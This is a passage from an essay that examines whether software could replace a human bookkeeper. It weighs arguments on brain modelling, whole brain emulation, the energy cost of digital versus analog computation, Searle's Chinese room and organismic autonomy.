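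Landgrebe and Smith also offer a short general proof. Any program runs on a computer, which is an orderly system that obeys explicit rules, so they conclude that a program can model only orderly systems. Simon thinks this confuses what a program is with what it represents. He mentions the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid turn on or off according to a few fixed rules. Although the rules are orderly, you generally have to run a pattern to find out what it will do.

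Simon argues that it is hard to name an intellectual ability that people have and computation couldn't provide, though he doesn't claim to have shown that computers can be intelligent. His argument applies with little change to software that works autonomously. Landgrebe and Smith's objection remains serious for someone who wants a copy of a particular person.

### Learning without a model

Evolution produced the human brain without equations describing brains, through variation and selection among an immense number of organisms over a few billion years. A capable system can therefore arise without an explicit model. This doesn't establish that such a system can be software, since evolution worked with living tissue.

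Training a neural network resembles this in one respect. The programmer starts with random weights, measures the error on some examples, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody has to write down how people recognize faces to train a network that recognizes them. Landgrebe and Smith call the result an "implicit model", and say that the machine has only computed an optimization and hasn't learned anything. Rapaport replies that learning might be just this sort of computation.

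The trained network is a model of the task, or at least of the examples, not of the brain. The argument that AGI needs a predictive model of the brain therefore doesn't apply to it unless emulation is the only route to AGI. Landgrebe and Smith object to training for a separate reason, that training data don't match the future. They also allow that large language models are computable partial models of a complex system, since these produce mostly correct syntax, and linguists didn't have to complete a grammar of English before they could be built.

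Landgrebe and Smith treat AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go better than the best human players, as a special case. They admit that it found strategies that weren't in its examples. But Go has exact rules, so the program could play against itself millions of times, and every game had a clear winner. A company's affairs have no complete set of rules, and a program can't rerun last March with a different decision to see whether the customer would have stayed. This is a real obstacle to learning long, open-ended work, but some feedback is still available, such as whether totals match and whether customers eventually pay. Rapaport suggests another source of feedback, Turing's proposal to raise a machine among people, starting with a kind of childhood, though Rapaport thinks this would need a new theory of learning.

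### Turing's Wager

*The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) gives a more practical reason for pessimism, based on Turing's small Manchester program, which took in one number and returned another. Turing doubted that anyone could learn to predict its answers even in a thousand years. The brain has tens of thousands of inputs and does far more complicated things with them, so a full mathematical description of it should take even longer. This argument has become known as Turing's Wager.

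Even if each of the program's 1,000 units of storage held only one binary digit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible contents, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Thwaites and colleagues conclude that faster computers won't help much. They also note that few researchers have proposed equations for abilities such as understanding language, so the computer often has nothing to test.

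Opening the Manchester machine would make an investigator's job much easier, because she could read the 1,000 units directly. Thwaites and colleagues agree that measurements inside the brain narrow the search in the same way, but they think these measurements have so far revealed only a very small part of what happens there.

Turing's program was also unusually hard to model from examples, because he chose it to be unpredictable. You couldn't use its answer to one number to predict its answer to the next. People are more regular. If the bookkeeper chases a customer who owes $1,000, she will almost certainly chase the same customer for $1,001. A network trained on examples depends on this regularity, and it can approximate her behavior without recovering the calculations in her head.

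Thwaites and colleagues say the wager makes modeling the brain time-consuming, not impossible. They recommend building models for particular illnesses or devices rather than modeling the whole brain. They end with Turing's remark that we know of no circumstances in which we could say "We have searched enough." In Turing's paper, the quotation continues, "There are no such laws." Turing was answering people who thought that human behavior follows no laws because nobody had found any, and he used the Manchester program to show that laws can exist where observers can't find them. His example therefore supports Landgrebe and Smith's view that a model is hard to get, but counts against them if they infer from past failures that no model exists.

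### Denning on knowledge that nobody can put into words

In *Turing's Mistake*, a book its publisher announced in 2026, the computer scientist Peter Denning (2027) argues that human-level AI may be out of reach because so much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't articulate it. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists common sense, everyday dealings with other people, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. A computer can only process what someone has encoded in a physical form. Denning concludes that no one can encode tacit knowledge because no one can say what it consists of. He calls this the representation problem.

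His examples are a violinist who plays beautifully but can't tell a pupil how, and Cyc, the project to type common sense into a database. After forty years Cyc had 25 million entries but still lacked the background that an expert relies on.

Cyc is good evidence that people can't type in everything they know, but a machine might acquire such knowledge in another way. The bookkeeper may sense that an invoice is forged without being able to explain why. If she sorts ten thousand invoices into "fine" and "suspicious", a network can learn from her judgments even though the data doesn't include her reasons. Its weights then encode something that neither she nor the programmer could have stated.

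Denning seems to accept this. He writes that neural networks will form tacit knowledge of their own, which people won't be able to read. That is a reason to expect machines to be hard to understand and to align with human intentions, one of his main worries. But if tacit knowledge can exist in a network's weights, being tacit doesn't keep knowledge out of a computer.

His argument is stronger for knowledge that leaves few traces. A camera can record the violinist's arm, but not the pressure she feels in her fingertips or what the music is like for her. Landgrebe and Smith similarly claim that practical intelligence operates below consciousness and that suitable training data for it could never exist. Sensors could supply some of the missing data, such as the pressure. What the music is like for her is a matter of consciousness, and a program could keep accounts without being conscious. Denning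 doesn't expect machines without human-level intelligence to stay under control. He warns that networks of AI agents could cause severe problems for people, and considers this a greater threat than superintelligence.

### How far whole brain emulation has come

Researchers who want to emulate a brain have made very different amounts of progress on the equations, the constants and the starting state.

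Neuroscientists have had good equations for parts of the brain since 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how a spike forms and travels in the giant axon of the squid. From measurements on a short stretch of axon, they calculated that a spike should travel at 18.8 meters per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Single nerve cells are among the better-modeled things in biology, even though, as Landgrebe and Smith remark, a standard neuroscience textbook of nearly 1,700 pages contains almost no mathematics. That absence reflects how neuroscientists are trained. Equations for how synapses change with experience are much less certain, and an emulation that couldn't learn would soon be useless as a bookkeeper.

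The constants include the brain's wiring. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete map of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. In 2025 another group released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. The largest map of mammalian brain tissue in 2025, from the MICrONS project, covers a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos.

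Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model in 2024. They took the connections from the map and gave every neuron the same rule, which was to add up its inputs and fire when the total reached a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The model leaves out much, including direct electrical connections between cells, most of the chemicals that change a fly's state over minutes or hours, and any ability to learn. It succeeds on short paths from a sensation to a movement, where wiring matters most.

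Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, knew the wiring of the fly's visual system but not the strengths of its synapses or the properties of its cells. They trained a network with that wiring to detect motion, and the training filled in the missing values. The model's neurons then behaved much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. Learning supplied constants that nobody had measured, which Landgrebe and Smith think can't happen for a whole brain, but it did so for only one part of a small brain and one well-defined task.

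In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues reported on a network trained on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice. It predicted how neurons would respond to new videos, and needed only a little data from a new mouse to do the same for that animal. It models what the cells do while a mouse watches a screen, so it can't predict what the mouse would do next.

Other results show how much a wiring map can miss. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete map of their wiring since 1986, but there is still no model that reproduces all the worm's behavior. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the others. The signals often didn't spread as expected from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't wired to. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in 2025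 that networks with identical wiring can behave quite differently if the properties of their cells differ. They also found that recording from a small share of the neurons was often enough to remove the ambiguity. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that the constants are hard to get, but this last finding suggests that researchers needn't measure every one.

The starting state is probably the smallest problem. Nobody could record the position of every particle in a brain, but who a person is doesn't depend on those exact positions. During some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients who survive usually wake with their memories and skills. Whatever made them who they were must have persisted in the brain's structure and chemistry, so an emulation could start from an approximate resting state.

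Mapping a mammal's brain would still take an enormous amount of work. Even with software doing most of the tracing, people spent roughly 33 person-years correcting errors in the FlyWire map. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a mouse brain would take around 16,000 person-years, and a human brain around 20 million. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a fly's, which would raise these figures, while better software would lower them. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping one whole mouse brain would cost billions of dollars.

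## Would a digital substitute for a brain cost too much to run?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a third of what an old 60-watt light bulb uses. Even if we had a complete model of a brain, running it on a digital computer might take more electricity than anyone could afford. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta gives a careful version of this argument in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). She grants that a suitable program may exist and considers what it would take to run.

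### Medium dependence

Philosophers call a process medium independent if it doesn't matter what material it runs in. Morse code is an example, since people can send it with flashes of light, sounds or marks on paper. But Babbage's mechanical computer was universal too, and nobody could build one big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. Chirimuuta therefore defines a practical kind of independence. A system has it if there is a formal description of the system that meets two conditions:

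1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description accounts for everything the system is known to do.

She thinks no description of the brain meets both conditions. Artificial neural networks meet the first but leave out the brain's chemistry, including the reactions that change synapses as an animal learns. A molecular description might meet the second, but simulating those reactions takes too much computation for researchers to scale it up to even one brain circuit.

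Her reason for expecting nothing in between is evolutionary. If you signal with your arm by only raising or lowering it, each position conveys one bit. If the person watching can tell 32 angles apart, each position conveys five bits, but the code now depends on how an arm moves, and you couldn't transfer it to a lamp that is either on or off. A computer chip is like the arm with only two positions. It ignores nearly all of its material's physical properties, and its owner pays for fans to keep one of them, temperature, from interfering. Animals with a limited food supply couldn't be so wasteful. Their brains do most of their signaling through local chemical reactions that use little energy, many of them adapted from reactions that already kept cells alive. They reserve spikes, which use more energy, for fast messages over long distances. A digital copy would have to calculate what the brain's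 material does without any calculation.

Chirimuuta concludes that "human-like AGI running on digital hardware is not feasible." By human-like AGI she means an AI that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates the brain's own algorithms. She doesn't rule out that digital networks have, or will have, an "alien" form of intelligence. Her conclusion therefore covers a digital copy of the bookkeeper but not a program that keeps the books by some other method. It also doesn't depend on continuity, since she says she is not arguing that the brain is an analog computer. She expects that only living cells could run human-like AGI affordably, which would exclude silicon analog chips as well.

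The argument from evolution gives good reason to think that a digital copy would use more energy than a brain, but it is much weaker evidence of how much more. An animal has to run its brain on the food it can find, while a company can buy a thousand times as much power if the work is valuable enough. Even if a brain uses some chemical detail, a simulation might be able to replace that detail with a simple rule. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail a model needs, and she cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

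### Why precision makes analog computing expensive

The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, compared the resources that the two kinds of computing need. An analog machine needs fewer parts, because one wire can carry a number that a digital machine spreads over many. But the analog machine has to keep the noise on that wire very low to be precise, and halving the noise takes about four times the energy or material. For a precision of *b* bits, which means 2ᵇ distinguishable levels, the costs grow roughly like this:

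analog cost ∝ 4ᵇ

digital cost ∝ *b* or a small power of *b*, such as *b*²

Sarpeshkar (2014), in *Analog synthetic biology*, compared analog and digital ways for a yeast cell to add two numbers. In the analog version, each number controls one gene, and both genes make the same protein, so the amount of protein represents the sum. In the digital version, a different kind of protein represents each bit inside the adder, with about 20,000 molecules for a 1 and 100 for a 0, or 10,050 on average. Adding *b*-bit numbers takes 17*b* − 7 kinds of protein. For eight bits, that is 129 kinds and about 1.3 million molecules.

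The analog cell needs many molecules for a different reason. It makes them at random moments, so the number fluctuates, and it takes four times as many to make the fluctuations half as large relative to the total. Sarpeshkar found that the two methods need about the same number of molecules, roughly a million, at nearly eight bits. Taking a million as the analog cost at eight bits, one can fill in the rest:

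| Precision | Molecules, analog | Molecules, digital |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4,000 | 610,000 |
| 6 bits | 60,000 | 950,000 |
| 8 bits | 1 million | 1.3 million |
| 10 bits | 16 million | 1.6 million |
| 12 bits | 260 million | 2 million |

At four bits of precision, the analog method needs about 1/150 as many molecules as the digital one, but at twelve bits it needs about 130 times as many. The precision at which the two methods are equal depends on the technology and on whether you count molecules or power. If you count power, it is nearly ten bits, where one addition would use almost the cell's whole energy supply. If 2,000 molecules were enough to represent a 1, it would be about seven bits.

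A design that mixes analog and digital methods can do better than either alone. On the same scale, a purely analog adder would need 65 billion molecules to reach sixteen bits. Sarpeshkar describes an experimental silicon chip that adds sixteen-bit numbers with four analog units, each accurate to only four bits. The units interact much as columns do when a person adds on paper and carries. He thinks the brain also combines analog and digital methods, and that this is an important reason it uses so little power, which he put at 12 watts. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026) repeats the comparison and calls this kind of cooperation essential for analog computing to reach arbitrary precision.

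These relations between precision and energy use make it hard to defend the second premise on both grounds. According to *Recent Development in Analog Computation* (2015), signals in the brain are typically only one to ten times as strong as the noise. Analog computing uses little energy at that level, so a proponent can reasonably say that a digital machine will use more energy for each signal. But a signal that coarse takes only a few bits to record, so they can't also say that the brain's values are too fine for a digital machine.

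### How much computation, and how much power

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to do what a brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than thirty experts and measured computing power in floating-point operations per second. These operations are additions, multiplications and similar calculations on numbers with a movable decimal point. One of his methods is to estimate the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks. A simple calculation illustrates this method. By Knight's figures for neurons and synapses, a brain has about 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. If each receives one spike a second, and the model does one multiplication and one addition per spike, the model needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

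Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. The 10²¹ figure is related to a physical limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a brain using 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. It limits how much the brain can compute if it computes by erasing bits, but a simulation might need thousands of operations to reproduce a single chemical event that takes the brain almost no energy. This is the possibility Chirimuuta has in mind.

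These are rough estimates from 2020, and their publisher, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), now warns that some of the report may be outdated. *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* (2023) gives a figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁶, near the top of Carlsmith's range.

The same source gives the speed and power of Frontier, the fastest digital supercomputer at the time. It did 1.194 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 22.7 megawatts, which is about 19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Frontier's test used long, precise numbers. For 8-bit numbers, Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, puts a good digital chip at 0.15 to 0.2 picojoules for one multiplication and one addition, or at most 0.1 each. That includes the small memories next to the arithmetic circuits but not the rest of the computer. The best hardware of 2026 should do at least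 as well as these older machines. Multiplying gives the power a digital substitute would need, and at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the cost of electricity:

| Operations per second | Power at Frontier's efficiency | Power on the 8-bit chip | Cost per hour at Frontier's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 190 watts | 1 watt | 2 cents |
| 10¹⁵ | 19 kilowatts | 100 watts | $1.90 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.9 megawatts | 10 kilowatts | $190 |
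| 10²¹ | 19 gigawatts | 100 megawatts | $1.9 million |

At 10¹⁵ operations per second, electricity for a digital bookkeeper would cost less than a human bookkeeper's wages, even at Frontier's efficiency. At 10¹⁷, it would cost more than most companies would pay. Within the range Carlsmith finds plausible, the power needed runs from 1 watt to 1.9 megawatts. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the brain, and the rest from the choice of hardware. If the chemistry requires a thousand times more than 10¹⁵, the substitute would need most of Frontier's capacity. Chirimuuta says someone still has to estimate how much computation the chemistry would take.

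The cost includes hardware as well as electricity. In 2020, ten graphics chips that together did 10¹⁵ operations per second cost about $100,000. Carlsmith warns that enough memory, and fast enough access to it, are often harder to provide than arithmetic. Eugene Izhikevich's simulation on the scale of a human brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

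People often compare a brain with a whole supercomputer, which makes the gap in power use look more certain than it is, because the comparison doesn't show that the two do the same amount of work. Chirimuuta quotes a paper that compares the brain's 17 watts with the 2 megawatts used by a large computing cluster and calls the difference "up to six orders of magnitude". The ratio is about 118,000, or five orders of magnitude.

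The gap also changes over time. In 1998, Sarpeshkar compared the brain with a 1995 microprocessor that did 6.25 million operations per joule, and found the brain at least ten million times more efficient. At the microprocessor's rate, 10¹⁵ operations per second would have taken 160 megawatts. Frontier did about 53 billion operations per joule, more than 8,000 times as many, though the two machines' operations aren't quite the same. The electricity a digital brain would have needed in 1998 therefore reflected the chips of the time and didn't show that such a brain was physically impossible.

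### What digital machines get for the extra energy

Geoffrey Hinton, whose remark about simulating the brain prompted Stewartson's reply, argues that digital hardware has an advantage that the power figures don't include. An engineer can copy a digital network's weights exactly and run the same network on thousands of machines. Each copy can learn from different data, and the engineer can then average the changes to their weights and apply the result to every copy, so that each benefits from all the data. The connection strengths in a brain, or in an analog machine that has learned to exploit the peculiarities of its own parts, wouldn't work in another brain or machine, so what it has learned is lost when it dies or breaks.

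If a thousand copies of a bookkeeping program each process a different company's invoices for a month, they can pool a thousand months of experience. A human bookkeeper can pass on her knowledge only by talking, writing and demonstrating. A sentence contains perhaps a few hundred bits of information, while two copies of a network with a billion 8-bit weights can exchange eight billion bits. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

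Exact copying also lets many machines share the results of one training run, whereas each person has to be trained separately. Training a network usually takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁹ operations to train but uses about 10¹⁰ to classify an image, a billion times fewer. If a million machines run copies of the network, each machine's share of the training computation is enough to classify a thousand images.

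Hinton's point means that a fair comparison has to include the cost of training as well as electricity. Evolution favored a brain that one animal could feed, but a company might sensibly choose a machine that uses a hundred times more power if that let it copy its best worker. Sharing the training doesn't make a digital machine cheaper to run by the hour, though, and a simulated brain might be so expensive to run that sharing wouldn't help much.

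### Analog chips and coarse numbers

Engineers are trying to save energy by building analog chips for neural networks, and their results show how much precision such networks need. An analog chip can store each weight as the conductance of a small component, which determines how much current passes through it at a given voltage. When the chip applies the inputs as voltages, the current through each component is the product of an input and a weight. The currents add up where they meet on a shared wire, and these multiplications and additions make up most of the network's arithmetic. A digital chip spends much of its energy fetching weights from a separate memory, which the analog chip doesn't have to do.

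Converting between analog and digital signals uses up part of the saving. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites an analysis of one design in which the converters and other supporting circuits use about half the energy. When noise limits a converter's precision, each extra bit takes about four times the power. Even coarse weights can require high precision. If each weight has 32 levels and a wire adds up 256 products, the total can have about 32 × 256 = 8,192 levels, which takes 13 bits to read exactly.

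Engineers therefore restrict analog designs to low precision. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 8 bits. Beyond that, energy use grows exponentially with precision, while that of comparable digital designs grows with the square of the precision. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an analog design but says that analog is "not universally superior" and suits work that tolerates errors. For higher precision, *A Hybrid-Domain Floating-Point Compute-in-Memory Architecture* (2025) estimates that a chip that combines analog and digital steps would do 1.53 times as much work per joule as a fully digital one. That saving is useful but far smaller than the gap in energy use between a digital brain and a real one, which some estimates put at a factor of thousands.

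A network trained on digital machines can also run on an analog chip, which weakens Hinton's contrast somewhat. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) tests a way of doing this without retraining the network. One difficulty is that a few values in a network are often much larger than the rest. A 4-bit converter has only sixteen levels, so if it must cover the largest value, most of the others round to nearly the same level. The method mixes the values before converting them. One such mixing step, a Hadamard rotation, turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, and a matching step can undo it.

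The tests covered two image-recognition networks and a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using converters of 4, 6 and 8 bits. Some took place days after the weights had been stored, because stored analog values drift. With one setting for a whole array of components, the method matched the unmodified networks with a separate setting for each column, or outperformed them by up to 6 percentage points. The copies on two chips can work even though they still won't be identical.

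Digital networks tolerate coarse values too. Murmann wrote in 2021 that engineers could reduce the numbers in a trained network to 4 bits or fewer, especially if they had added noise during training. OpenAI's gpt-oss language models, released for anyone to download in August 2025, store most of their weights in little more than 4 bits each. About sixteen levels per weight are evidently enough for a network to write fluent text and working programs. Four bits is close to the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse, although the two figures measure different things.

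Learning usually takes more precision than using what one has learned. Murmann put the minimum for training at about 8 bits, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) finds training harder on analog chips because noise and drift interfere with small changes to the weights. It suggests doing the multiplications in analog and updating the weights digitally. These results show that a system can perform complicated tasks without precise values in each of its parts, though they concern artificial networks and don't prove that a brain could work with values this coarse. A proponent who thinks the bookkeeper's work requires precise values therefore has to explain what makes that work different.

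### When a cost becomes a limit

A digital substitute for a brain would be impossible to run if it needed more energy than the sun gives off. Chirimuuta recognizes that energy needs could be prohibitive in this way, but leaves open whether the limit she describes is that extreme or only reflects how much energy people can currently supply. If it reflects current supply, better chips or more power stations could remove it.

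Showing that the cost is prohibitive in principle would require a minimum number of operations and a minimum energy for each one. Landauer's principle roughly supplies the second, by setting a minimum energy for erasing one bit. The 19 picojoules Frontier uses per operation is about six billion times that minimum. Even if one operation has to erase ten thousand bits, engineers could in principle still reduce the energy by a factor of about 600,000.

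Nobody has a useful minimum for the number of operations a digital substitute would need. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that it is required, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. If a copy of the bookkeeper's brain had to simulate every relevant molecule, the minimum for doing so would apply to that copy, but not to a program that closed the accounts by another method. Without a minimum that covers such programs, the cost argument can show only that a digital worker would be expensive, or that its buyers would have to wait for better hardware.

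## Does a simulated process act, or only describe acting?

Even if a digital computer could run a complete model of a bookkeeper's brain accurately enough, a proponent of the analog-digital argument could still object that the computer only describes a brain at work, as a weather program describes rain without wetting anything. This objection defends the third premise, that nothing can be fully autonomous unless it reproduces the brain's processes, by denying that simulating a process reproduces it.

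The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known form of this objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighborhood, a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, or simulations of lactation and photosynthesis to produce milk and sugar. He asked why anyone would then suppose that a simulation of understanding really understands.

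### The room and the water pipes

Searle's main argument is a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book written in English. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in the rule book and passes back other Chinese shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions about the stories, and the shapes he passes back are answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer that follows the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. He argues that both lack intentionality, the property that makes a mental state be about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather.

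Some critics of Searle's Chinese room argument replied that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, and that the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. The critics can reply that the man might carry out the process in his head without sharing whatever understanding it produces, and the two sides have never settled this.

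In another reply, which is closer to whole brain emulation, the program simulates every nerve impulse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responds by imagining the man operating a huge set of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse. The man opens and closes valves according to the rules, and correct Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand the answers, so copying the pattern of firing leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding.

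Water flows continuously through the pipes in Searle's example, but he doesn't think this gives the system intentionality. He believes intentionality probably depends on the brain's biochemistry, and he leaves open whether some other chemistry could produce it. His objection therefore doesn't rest on the difference between analog and digital. By his argument, an analog chip that followed a neuron's equations would also lack intentionality unless it had the brain's causal powers.

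Searle also assumes competence, because he stipulates that the man's answers are perfect. If the sheets were invoices and the man's replies were payment orders, the suppliers would get their money even though he had no idea he was paying anyone. Searle accepts that something can have an ability without understanding, and says that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality."

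Searle's thought experiment assumes a perfect rule book, but that doesn't show that anyone could write one. A proponent might say that no rules would be enough to handle a month of surprises unless whoever followed them understood the business. That is a reasonable conjecture about performance, but the thought experiment can't support it, because the performance in it never fails.

### Rain, sums and an autopilot

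Chandaria and colleagues compare a simulated hurricane with a simulated pocket calculator. A program that copies the calculator's circuits will output 4 when someone types 2 + 2, so it really adds the numbers. They draw the same contrast between a simulated curry, which feeds nobody, and digital currency, which is real currency. They conclude that Searle's comparison with rainstorms settles nothing about consciousness, because it assumes that a mind is like a hurricane rather than a calculator.

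We can sort other processes by asking what has to exist at the end for the process to have taken place:

| Process | What it has to produce | Can a program do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Water on the ground | No |
| Digestion | Nutrients in the blood | No |
| Addition | The right sum | Yes |
| Planning a route | A usable route | Yes |
| Steering an aircraft | An aircraft on course | Yes, if someone connects it to the aircraft |
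| Paying an invoice | Money in the supplier's account | Yes, if someone connects it to the bank |

An autopilot shows how the connection works. Suppose an aircraft should be flying due east, at a heading of 90 degrees, but has drifted to 94:

1. A sensor measures the heading, and the computer receives the number 94.
2. The program subtracts 90 to get an error of 4 degrees, multiplies the error by 1.5, and calls for a bank of 6 degrees to the left.
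3. Motors move the control surfaces on the wings until the aircraft banks by that amount.
4. The aircraft turns, the sensor measures the heading again, and the program repeats the calculation, perhaps twenty times a second.

At 100 meters per second, a bank of 6 degrees turns the aircraft by about 0.6 degrees each second. The bank gets shallower as the error shrinks, and after twenty seconds the aircraft is about 0.2 degrees off course, ignoring wind and roll time. Although the program works only with digital numbers, the passengers physically travel east.

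An engineer can also run the autopilot program at her desk, connected to a simulated aircraft. It receives the same kinds of numbers and sends the same kinds of commands as it does in flight. The simulated aircraft can't carry anyone, just as simulated rain can't get anyone wet. The program is the same in both places, and whether it steers a real aircraft depends on what it is connected to.

Searle considered a similar case, a computer inside a robot with a television camera and motorized limbs. He then imagined the man with the rule book inside the robot. Some of the man's symbols now come from the camera and some of his replies drive the motors, though he doesn't know it. Searle says the robot has no mental states and is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program." He doesn't deny that it moves, which is what matters for getting work done.

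He also writes that a formal program's only causal power is to produce its own next stage when a machine runs it. But in a machine, that next stage is a physical event, and it can include a voltage on a wire that leads to a motor. A bookkeeper's brain also only sends impulses to the muscles in her fingers, so a proponent who says that the motor acts and the program merely sends instructions would have to say the same of her muscles and her brain. A simulated brain in a simulated office would pay nobody, but it would pay real suppliers if an engineer connected its outgoing nerve signals to a real keyboard.

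Working autonomy belongs in the same category as steering and paying invoices, because we judge all three by the work done. An autopilot that holds a heading has very little autonomy, since a pilot chooses the heading and the program applies one rule. The autopilot example shows only that an action can be real when its commands come from a digital computer, not whether software is competent enough to do the bookkeeper's whole month of work.

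### Organisms that make themselves

The comparison with rain applies much better to biological autonomy, which requires a system to produce and maintain itself. A simulated cell builds no real membrane, and if it starves in the simulation, nothing happens to the computer. Jaeger's essay *The Cyborg Myth*, based on a talk he gave in Vienna in February 2026, argues that because organisms make themselves, nobody will ever upload a mind to a computer.

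He relies on a model of the cell by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, in which three processes keep one another going:

1. Enzymes, which are folded proteins, help the cell join amino acids into chains.
2. The chains fold into working proteins, but usually only if the acidity and the concentrations of salts and other substances in the cell are right.
3. Proteins in the cell's membrane keep those conditions right by letting some substances through and pumping others in or out.

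A cell takes in food and energy, but it makes everything that keeps its own processes running. A factory makes a computer's hardware, a programmer writes its rules, and the software can't rebuild the chip it runs on. Jaeger considers the objection that software could run the factory. He answers that something else would have had to build the factory's machines, and something else would have had to build the machines that built those.

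Cells have the same problem. Each cell gets its first enzymes and its first membrane from a parent cell, and Jaeger admits it is hard to explain how the first cell got started. A factory that could build more factories would also need only one predecessor. Von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine might read its own description and build a copy of itself. Jaeger is right that no computer today does anything like what a cell does, but this is a limit of how people build computers now. He accepts that organisms with a very different chemistry may exist, although he thinks metal and silicon are probably too rigid.

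None of this requires continuity. Jaeger says that organisms and machines differ in how their parts are organized, not in what they are made of, so an analog computer from a factory is no more alive than a laptop. He even relies on cells being discrete when he objects to mind uploading. Defenders of uploading often imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job, until the whole brain is a machine, without the person noticing. Jaeger replies that each cell is a separate unit, so we can't assume the mind would continue smoothly through every swap.

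He also objects that nobody can list everything a neuron does. It responds to hormones, growth factors and neighboring cells that aren't neurons, and its responses change with its history, so we could never be sure that a device was a complete replacement. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to survive the procedure. It matters less to an employer, who would only need to know whether the bookkeeper still did her job after each swap and could check the accounts to find out.

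Jaeger goes further and claims that organisms can do things no algorithm ever will. He bases this on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's argument that a simulation can capture some of what a living system does but never everything it might do, because the system keeps changing its own rules. Even if Rosen was right, an incomplete simulation might be good enough to do bookkeeping for thirty years.

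Jaeger's definition of a machine is also too strict to support the claim. He defines a machine as a physical system that a universal Turing machine can simulate perfectly. As Deutsch recognized, a Turing machine can't perfectly simulate any system that varies continuously. Jaeger's own example of a machine is a wooden sailing ship, which doesn't meet his definition if its planks bend continuously. To show that software can't have working autonomy, he would need to name some work that organisms can do and software can't.

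### Finding new uses for things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, do name something, the ability to find new uses for things. Their argument is about general intelligence, and its main steps are:

1. An organism has to maintain itself, so it has needs, and its needs give it goals.
2. Because it has goals, the things around it are opportunities or obstacles, which psychologists call affordances.
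3. General intelligence requires finding new affordances, for example by improvising with whatever is at hand.
4. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
5. An algorithm can't deal with possibilities that nobody can define in advance.
6. So no algorithm can find and use new affordances as organisms do, even if it controls a robot.

For example, a customer who owes money has stopped answering the bookkeeper's letters and calls. She sends him a one-cent payment and types "Please call me about invoice 212" in the reference field, knowing that he reads his bank statements. Banks didn't design payments to get a debtor's attention, and no manual told her to use one this way.

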